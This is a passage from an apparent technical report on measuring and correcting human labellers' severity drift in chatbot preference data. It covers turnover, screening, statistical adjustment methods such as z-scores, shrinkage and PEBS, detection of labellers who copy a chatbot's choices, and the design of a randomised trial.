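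The company can look for this by comparing an account's ratings of shared items from one session to the next. With 25 items from each person, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.25, so a gap of 0.8 would stand out. Such a gap doesn't prove that two people are using the account, since one person's standard can also jump, but the company can use it to decide which accounts to ask about.

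Labellers who submit a chatbot's choices can look like unusually good raters. Suppose 30% of the pool uses the same chatbot, and honest labellers agree with each other and with the chatbot 70% of the time. Someone who copies the chatbot then matches a random colleague 79% of the time, while an honest labeller does so only 70% of the time. A bonus for agreement would therefore pay the copiers more. Peer prediction is vulnerable too, because it rewards correlation between labellers whatever its source.

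Repeating items may not expose labellers who copy their answers from a chatbot either. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares monitoring by experts with monitoring by self-consistency, and a labeller copying from a chatbot that gives the same answer to the same question would easily pass a self-consistency check. Swapping the order of the two responses is a better test if the chatbot favours one position. When the provider updates the chatbot, the standards of everyone copying from it may shift on the same day.

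A more direct check is to run popular chatbots on the shared pairs and compare their choices with each labeller's. If honest labellers agree with a given chatbot 70% of the time, each has only a 0.16% chance of matching it on at least 24 of 25 pairs. A pool of 200 honest labellers would produce about 0.3 such matches per chatbot tested. The check needs pairs on which people disagree, because honest labellers will match the chatbot almost every time on easy ones.

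### How turnover limits feedback

Feedback changes the scoring only of people who stay. Suppose newcomers' severities have a standard deviation of 0.40 points, and each round of feedback removes 40% of every labeller's deviation from the common standard. Those who stay keep 60% of their deviation, so their variance falls to 0.36 times what it was. If the company replaces a share *p* of the pool each round, the variance *V* just after the newcomers arrive settles where

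$$V=(1-p)\,0.36\,V+0.16\,p \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt{V}=\sqrt{\frac{0.16\,p}{1-0.36\,(1-p)}}$$

Here 0.16 is 0.40 squared. The table gives results for three replacement rates. The fourth column adds the error in a report based on 25 shared items (0.18) and random drift of 0.10 per round, as in the earlier model of a single rater. The last column gives the results if error-free feedback removed the whole deviation in one round and nobody drifted.

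| Replaced each round | Average stay | Steady SD | With report error and drift | With perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 rounds | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 3.3 rounds | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 1.7 rounds | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

With 5% replacement, feedback reduces the spread from 0.40 to 0.11. With 60% replacement, the spread only falls to 0.33, and even perfect feedback would do little better, because only 40% of each intake stays long enough to apply one report and 16% long enough to apply two.

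At high turnover, the company gains more by improving its intake than by improving its reports. The steady spread is proportional to the newcomers' spread, so halving the newcomers' spread from 0.40 to 0.20 would also halve the steady spread. At 60% replacement, it would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, a larger reduction than any improvement in the reports could achieve.

The replacement rates in the table are assumptions. Lambert's example of a contract with six weekly deliveries allows at most six rounds, and a developer that changes vendors replaces the whole pool at once. Zhang and Esposito found that roster changes can distort results in small teams too. A company can calculate its own rate from its account codes, if those codes last, and then decide how much to spend on feedback.

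### Screening and short training

A company can narrow the spread in newcomers' severity by screening applicants or training them. Suppose each applicant rates 20 items with good reference scores, which measures their severity with an error of about 0.20. If the company rejects everyone whose measured severity is more than 0.3 points off, it turns away half the applicants, and the severities of the rest have a standard deviation of about 0.22. If it instead shows applicants their errors and they correct 40% of the error they are shown, the standard deviation falls to about 0.25 and the company keeps everyone. Training looks like the better option if newcomers respond to it that strongly.

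In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, Attali (2016) tested a training session in which people with little or no rating experience scored 20 essays and saw the correct score immediately after each one. The session also served as a test, and the 14 trainees who passed went on to score other essays. Their scores resembled those of 16 highly experienced raters in average, spread and reliability.

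This is encouraging for a company with high turnover, because it suggests that experience adds little once newcomers have learned the standard. But the trainees who failed didn't score the later essays, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the screening. The groups were also small. If severities varied by 0.40 points, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard deviation of 0.15 from chance alone. The essays also had correct scores to learn from, which many pairs of chatbot responses lack.

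Qualification tests predict later accuracy only weakly. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, Palermo (2022) analysed 1,329 raters at Measurement Incorporated who scored short answers in American school tests in 2017. The company had mixed in answers that experts had also scored, and the raters scored these 644,670 times. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rater was one point off on about one answer in seven. Raters with better qualification results made slightly smaller errors. Those who had missed a score by two points during qualification, but passed on another attempt, were 0.02 points less accurate later. Experience, education and current work as a teacher made no detectable difference.

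The prediction was weak partly because the tests were short. To qualify, a rater had to match the expert score on at least 7 of 10 answers in one of two sets. Ignoring the separate rule against two-point errors, someone who matches the experts on only 60% of answers would have about a 62% chance of reaching that mark in at least one set. Palermo's data also exclude raters who failed, so they understate the benefit of screening those raters out.

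Raters can be trained remotely. Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers (2010), in *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*, compared 120 raters in three training settings. Palermo cites the study as evidence that remote raters may be as accurate and reliable as those on site. He also cites two studies suggesting that online training works as well as training in person and probably takes less time.

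### Remote and evening work

Palermo's own data support remote scoring. Site-based raters' errors were 0.008 points larger than remote raters', with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.019, so working from home did not visibly increase errors. Evening raters' errors were 0.012 points larger than day raters' (0.001 to 0.023). This difference equals one extra one-point error in about 83 answers, which is too small to justify closing an evening shift.

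Raters chose their own shifts, so the small difference may come from who works in the evening rather than from the hour. Like Sykes and colleagues, Palermo measured only the size of errors, so his data can't show whether one shift was stricter than the other. For the same reason, his finding that the raters' collective accuracy stayed steady over time can't show whether they became stricter or more lenient.

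These raters were also better supervised than many labellers. Each belonged to a team whose leader could check their scores and answer questions. They all had a four-year degree and had passed an interview. The results show that people can score accurately from home under those conditions, but location may still matter under others.

### Working conditions and rater state

Some labellers may work under conditions that affect their judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise public reporting on data work, which describes low pay, insecure contracts, heavy workloads and little psychological support. Some vendors charge far more for the work than they pay the labellers. Most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people read violent or abusive material all day. Public sources rarely show whether the same people also compare chatbot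 responses.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that such strain could change what labellers prefer. A distressed labeller might favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval over ones that move on to practical advice. If strain affects a share *f* of the labels and raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by *δ*, the overall probability goes from $p_0$ to

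$$\bar{p}=p_0+f\delta$$

With *f* = 0.20 and *δ* = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap is 0.12 logits. Training can magnify this shift. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where *λ* is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point. At *λ* = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove such a bias. Checking agreement would not remove it either, because labellers under the same strain may agree with each other. Shared conditions also reduce how much information each label adds. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, and the labellers together provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured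 this correlation for preference labels, and the values of *f* and *δ* are also illustrative.

The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit to test for the bias, but contains no evidence that the bias occurs. The audit would measure how strongly chatbots validate users' feelings when given 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. A planned pilot would apply these measures to one open model at three stages of its training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot can't show that labellers' distress caused any pattern it finds. A company might have asked for warm responses, for instance, or trained the model on different conversations.

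To test their prediction that labellers' preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material, a company needs records of individual labellers. If it gives each labeller a stable code, it could randomise the order of the distressing and ordinary prompts they would see anyway, and include the same anchor pairs for everyone, each with one comforting response and one practical one. If labellers chose the comforting response more often after the distressing prompts than before them, that would be evidence of a short-term effect, but not of one that builds up over months.

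## Adjusting labels statistically and testing the result against feedback

Comparative feedback works only on labellers who stay long enough to read a report and are willing to act on it. A company can instead correct the scores afterwards, including those of labellers who have left. This also avoids pressuring labellers to copy the majority. Braun and Wainer (1989), in *Making Essay Test Scores Fairer With Statistics*, proposed such a correction for American essay exams, so that a grade would depend less on who read the essay and when.

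Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue for doing the same with human ratings of AI outputs. They regard good scoring design as the first line of defence, but an expensive one. They also point out that labellers hired for a temporary project may be fewer and less well trained than exam markers, so a few unusual raters can affect a larger share of the labels.

### Subtracting severity and rescaling scores

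The simplest adjustment removes a rater's estimated severity, $\hat\rho_r$, from every score. Because severity is positive for a strict rater, removing it means adding points:

$$y^{\text{adj}}_{ri}=y_{ri}+\hat\rho_r$$

If a rater scores 0.3 points too low, the adjustment changes their 4 to a 4.3. A reward model trained to predict ratings can use the adjusted score because it doesn't need whole numbers.

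However, correcting all of a rater's scores by the same amount can introduce new errors. The second reviewer in Zhang and Esposito's data was much stricter on response delays than on the structure of the conversation. Adding the overall gap of 0.79 standard deviations to all of that reviewer's scores would leave the delay scores 0.61 too low and make the structure scores 0.66 too high. A company that repairs the lowest-scoring part of its AI agent could then repair the wrong part.

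Subtraction also does nothing about central tendency. Rescaling is meant to correct severity and use of the scale together, by turning each score into a z-score:

$$z_{ri}=\frac{y_{ri}-\bar y_r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar y_r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of rater $r$'s scores. After the adjustment, each rater's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested z-scores on machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems, and a formula turned the errors into scores. The researchers drew repeated samples from these scores to simulate running the same evaluation many times, and checked how often a second run agreed with every significant difference between systems in the first. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because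 the clearest gains came in designs they advise against. They prefer designs in which the same rater scores every system's translation of a document and all raters do an equal share of the work.

Z-scores are comparable across raters only if the raters received similar work. If one rater's responses are worth 4.0 on average and another's 3.0, standardising both raters' scores erases a real difference of one point. Z-scores also don't separate noise from how much of the scale a rater uses. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1.0, each score carries noise of 0.9, and one rater halves every response's distance from the average. That rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1.03, against 1.35 for someone who uses the whole scale. Matching the two standard deviations multiplies the first rater's scores by 1.31, but restoring the true differences would take a factor of 2. It also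 makes the noise in those scores 31% larger.

Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, estimated how examiners differed in the practical exam for foreign-trained doctors. His model gave each examiner a severity and a slope, the number of points by which the examiner's totals rise from one overall grade to the next. After accounting for the grade, severity explained 33.5% of the remaining variance and slopes explained 6.8%. Homer then calculated the scores a typical examiner would have given for the same grades. Using these "fair" scores would have changed the exam result from fail to pass for 3.3% of candidates and from pass to fail for 0.4%.

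The fair scores raised the average pass mark by about one percentage point, whereas the adjustment in Homer's 2022 analysis of the same data lowered it by about three. The later model treats the overall grade as free of error and the earlier one doesn't, and neither choice is obviously wrong. A company therefore can't assume that statistical adjustment brings a score closer to the truth. Homer warns that correcting for examiners might do more harm than good in many contexts, and he doubts that anyone should apply such corrections to individual candidates.

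The choice of model also affected the ranking of AI systems in the OpenAI summary data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed. By plain averages, a system trained on human-written summaries ranked above one trained with human feedback. A statistical model with no terms for raters already reversed their order, and adding rater terms changed the ranking even more. So some of the change had nothing to do with rater severity, and there was no outside standard to show which ranking was right.

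### Shrinkage, short tenure and old estimates

An estimate of severity from a handful of labels is mostly noise, and subtracting it puts that noise into every score the labeller gave. Shrinkage limits the damage by keeping only part of the estimate. The share to keep is the same reliability, *R*, as in the calculation of regression to the mean:

$$R=\frac{\sigma_\rho^2}{\sigma_\rho^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}$$

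$\sigma_\rho$ is the standard deviation of true severity across the pool, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the noise in one label, and *n* is the number of labels on items with well-estimated scores. With a true spread of 0.3 and noise of 0.9, the company should keep 74% of a severity estimate based on 25 labels and 92% of one based on 100. If a labeller is estimated to be 0.50 points too strict, the company should add 0.37 points to each of that labeller's scores if the estimate is based on 25 labels, and 0.46 if it is based on 100.

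The table shows how much severity remains in the pool after each kind of correction. Without any correction the standard deviation is 0.30.

| Well-compared labels per labeller | Share of estimate to keep | SD left after subtracting the whole estimate | SD left after subtracting the shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 74% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

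With fewer than nine labels, subtracting the whole estimate makes the pool's calibration worse. Shrinkage does no harm on average if the company knows the two standard deviations, but it can't help much with a labeller who leaves after five shared items. Longford (1996), in *Adjustment for Reader Rating Behavior in the Test of Written English*, found a similar limit in data from 1994. Adjusting for differences between readers lowered the mean squared error for all essays except those graded by readers with small workloads.

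The company can at least wait until a labeller's contract ends and apply the final estimate to the first week's scores, which feedback can't affect. That helps only if the labeller's severity has stayed about the same. Correcting July's scores with June's estimates adds error if labellers' severities in the two months correlate below 0.5, the limit derived earlier for perfect estimates. Neither shrinkage nor more labels in June would change that limit. Multiplying June's shrunk estimates by the correlation prevents the added error, but the benefit is small. With 25 labels and a correlation of 0.6, the spread falls only from 0.30 to 0.26.

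Severity may also change within a single batch. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists as one weakness of common rating models their assumption that a rater's severity and consistency don't depend on the order of the work. The strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect would change severity in this way, since it would come and go with working conditions. Adjusting for a labeller's average severity over the month would then over-correct some scores and under-correct others.

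### PEBS: a straight line for each rater

Raj applied shrinkage to reward models in PEBS, which stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method compares each rater's scores with those of a reward model, so raters don't need to share items, but any error in the reward model affects the comparison. It has five steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences together.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts the rater's scores from the reward model's:

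$$s_{ri}=\alpha_r\,\hat q_i+\beta_r+\varepsilon_{ri}$$

3. Estimate how much the raters truly differ, by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. Do the same for the offsets.
4. Pull each rater's slope and offset towards the population's, more strongly for raters with few or noisy ratings.
5. Use the resulting line to predict ratings that the fit left out.

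In the formula, $s_{ri}$ is the rating, from 0 to 100, and $\hat q_i$ is the reward model's score for the response. The offset $\beta_r$ is higher for a lenient rater. The slope $\alpha_r$ is the number of rating points the rater adds for each additional unit of reward, so it is small for a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. The weight in step 4 has the same form as *R*. It is the variance of true differences divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate.

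Raj tested PEBS on the scores that 1,394 people gave to chatbot replies in PRISM. The baseline used the same straight line for everyone. Error here is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual ratings.

| Prediction method | Error, in points out of 100 | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's scores without a fitted line | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters (baseline) | 25.52 | |
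| Each rater's own line, without shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Each rater's own line, shrunk (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, PEBS lowered the error by 9.66% against the same kind of baseline.

The 8.58% gain is about two points on a 100-point scale, and most of it comes from correcting severity. Shrinking only the offsets lowered the error on PRISM by 7.46%. Raj found that this part of the gain appears even when the reward scores are shuffled and carry no information about the responses, so it comes from knowing whether a person usually gives high or low ratings. On PluriHarms, adjusting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, and it is not obvious why correcting severity alone would do so.

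The gain shrinks in tests closer to real use. It was 7.55% when the test ratings came later than the ones used for fitting, and 5.88% when they came from a conversation left out of the fitting. Another method, P-GenRM, which groups users into learned types, reached 8.13% in that second test. PEBS began to beat the shared line once a rater had given five ratings, whereas lines without shrinkage needed 20. With about three ratings, PEBS did worse than the shared line. It also predicted 28.1% of raters worse than the baseline did, and Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual views matter.

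PEBS may not transfer to the coarser scales that labelling companies often use. A formula had forecast the gain from PEBS to within 0.2 percentage points on four other datasets. On MultiPref, where people state preferences on a five-point scale, it predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the failure to the ratings not following a bell curve, which the method assumes they do.

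To correct labels, a company has to use each rater's line to convert ratings back into rewards. Suppose a rater's line is 40 + 10$\hat q$ and the population's is 50 + 8$\hat q$. A rating of 70 from this rater corresponds to a reward of 3, which is 74 on the common scale. This step adds two risks that the prediction test doesn't cover. Dividing by a small slope magnifies the noise in the rating, and a rater who uses the whole scale can still have a small slope because they disagree with the reward model about what is good.

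Better predictions of a rater's scores don't show that training on the corrected scores improves a model. A company could predict perfectly that a strict rater will give low marks without knowing any more about which responses are good. In Raj's test, the preferred response scored higher in 68.34% of pairs with or without the personal lines, because a line with a positive slope doesn't change the order of one person's responses.

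Raj reports two training experiments. In one, he relabelled preference pairs using the corrected scores and trained a chatbot directly on the new labels. Accuracy on pairs from people not seen in training rose by 12.90 percentage points for one base model, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.81 for another in a single run. But if both responses in a pair came from the same rater, the correction almost never changed which one scored higher. In that case, the gain would come from replacing people's choices with the reward model's, and relabelling with uncorrected scores, which would be the natural control, would have worked equally well.

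In the other experiment, a chatbot trained on uncorrected rewards collapsed once it moved far enough from its starting point, while one trained on corrected rewards did not. The correction also changes the scale of the rewards. Shrinking all rewards by the same factor has the same effect as strengthening the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point, so the change of scale alone might explain the result.

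### What adjustment cannot repair

No adjustment of this kind corrects a rater's inconsistency. Longford (1994), in *Reliability of Essay Rating and Score Adjustment*, distinguishes severity from inconsistency, which is variation within one rater's own scoring. Adding a constant to an erratic labeller's scores corrects their average but leaves the random errors in place. The company can only give those scores less weight. For example, if one labeller's noise is 1.8 points and another's is 0.9, the first labeller's scores should get a quarter of the weight given to the second's.

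A constant correction also can't fix a change in a labeller's criteria. If a labeller begins to value caution over accuracy, some responses will score too high and others too low. The company could estimate a separate correction for each kind of response, but it would first have to notice the change, and the change may reflect a legitimate disagreement about values.

Adjusting each labeller's scores does not remove drift shared by the whole pool, because that drift leaves every labeller's correction unchanged. If the company has anchors, it can estimate the shift and subtract it from everyone's scores. But when two responses have both received the top score, no calculation can recover a difference between them.

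### Correcting the same error twice

A company that both gives labellers feedback and adjusts their scores can overcorrect. Suppose a labeller is 0.40 points too strict in June, measured on 100 shared items. The company sends the labeller a report showing the gap and plans to add 0.37 points (92% of 0.40) to each of their July scores. After reading the report, the labeller scores 0.32 points higher and is now only 0.08 points too strict. The company still adds 0.37, which makes the July scores 0.29 points too lenient. If the labeller had ignored the report, the adjusted scores would have been only 0.03 points too strict.

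If a labeller corrects a share *k* of the gap and the company removes a share *R* using the old estimate, the share that remains is on average $1-k-R$, which is negative when $k+R>1$. The labellers who respond best to feedback therefore end up with the largest errors in the opposite direction, and the company may conclude from the adjusted scores that its reports don't work.

To prevent this, the company should treat each report as the start of a new period and estimate severity separately within it. Each estimate then uses fewer labels. With 100 shared items spread over four reporting periods, each period has 25, so the company can keep only 74% of each estimate instead of 92%. The company should also store the raw scores and base its reports on them, because a report based on adjusted scores would show a labeller who is still too strict almost no gap.

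### A trial of feedback and adjustment together

None of the feedback trials compared reports against statistical adjustment or measured whether either one improves a reward model. A company could test both at once by randomly dividing its labellers into two groups that rate the same responses on the same scale. After each round, one group would receive comparative reports, and the other would receive messages of similar length about the instructions, without any comparison.

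The company adjusts ratings after labellers submit them, so testing the adjustment doesn't require separate groups of labellers. Keeping a raw copy and an adjusted copy of each group's ratings produces four datasets: neither method, feedback only, adjustment only, and both. Both groups should receive the same information about the adjustment, in case knowing about it affects how they rate.

The company should measure the variance of severity on shared items that it used for neither the reports nor the adjustment. Otherwise the adjusted scores would look well calibrated just because they were fitted to those items. It should also insert hidden anchors and calculate the mean squared difference between labellers' scores and the reference scores. It could then detect labellers who have matched the pool without judging any better, and any drift the reports caused across the whole group.

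For the last measure, the company trains a reward model on each of the four datasets several times, because results vary from run to run. It then tests whether the reward models agree with a separate panel on new pairs of responses. The panel is separate because a reward model tested against the trial's own labellers could score well by learning habits that the whole pool shares. Panel members receive no reports, and they compare responses directly, so each member's severity applies equally to both responses and cancels out.

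The test set has to be large. Suppose that exactly one of two reward models agrees with the panel on 10% of the pairs. With 2,000 pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the company would probably miss an improvement of less than 2 points. With 8,000 pairs, it could detect an improvement of about 1 point, before allowing for differences between training runs.

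The shrinkage formula predicts how severity would change if feedback reduced its variance by 40% and the company adjusted scores using 25 shared items per labeller.

| Dataset | SD of remaining severity |
|---|---|
| Neither method | 0.30 |
| Feedback only | 0.23 |
| Adjustment only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.14 |

Feedback adds almost nothing to adjustment here because the calculation covers only constant severity, which adjustment can remove without labellers changing how they score. If the reports are worth sending to labellers whose scores the company already adjusts, those labellers should become more accurate on the anchors and the reward model should improve.

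To find the number of labellers it needs, the company can use a standard result about variances. If severities follow a bell curve, the logarithm of the variance measured in a group of *n* labellers has a sampling variance of about 2/(*n* − 1). For the difference between two groups, this doubles to 4/(*n* − 1). A 40% fall means that one variance is 0.6 times the other. To detect it with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

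$$n\approx 1+\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln 0.6)^2}\approx 121$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A 40% fall would result if every labeller closed about 23% of their gap. It is also close to the 40.56% fall that Wong, Roberts and Thistlethwaite reported for clinical examiners, though much of that fall may come from how their model divided the variance. Detecting a 20% fall would require about 632 labellers per group.

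The figure of 121 assumes the company knows each labeller's severity exactly. Measurement error adds the same amount to the variance in both groups, which makes the ratio harder to detect. With 100 shared items per labeller, the measured variances would be 0.098 and 0.062, and each group would need about 151 people, compared with about 260 if there were only 25 items.

If labellers' severity has heavier tails than the assumed bell curve, the trial needs to be larger, because a few extremely strict or lenient labellers can dominate the variance. With an excess kurtosis of 1 (a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is 0 for a bell curve), the 121 becomes about 181. The company can estimate the excess kurtosis from its existing labels before the trial. It can also test the result without assuming a bell curve, by reshuffling the group assignments many times and checking how often chance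 alone produces as large a difference.

If 30% of labellers leave before the final measurement, the company has to recruit 173 people per group to finish with 121. It should also compare the starting severity of the labellers who left each group. If the strictest labellers quit after reading their reports, the variance would fall even though no one had changed how they score.
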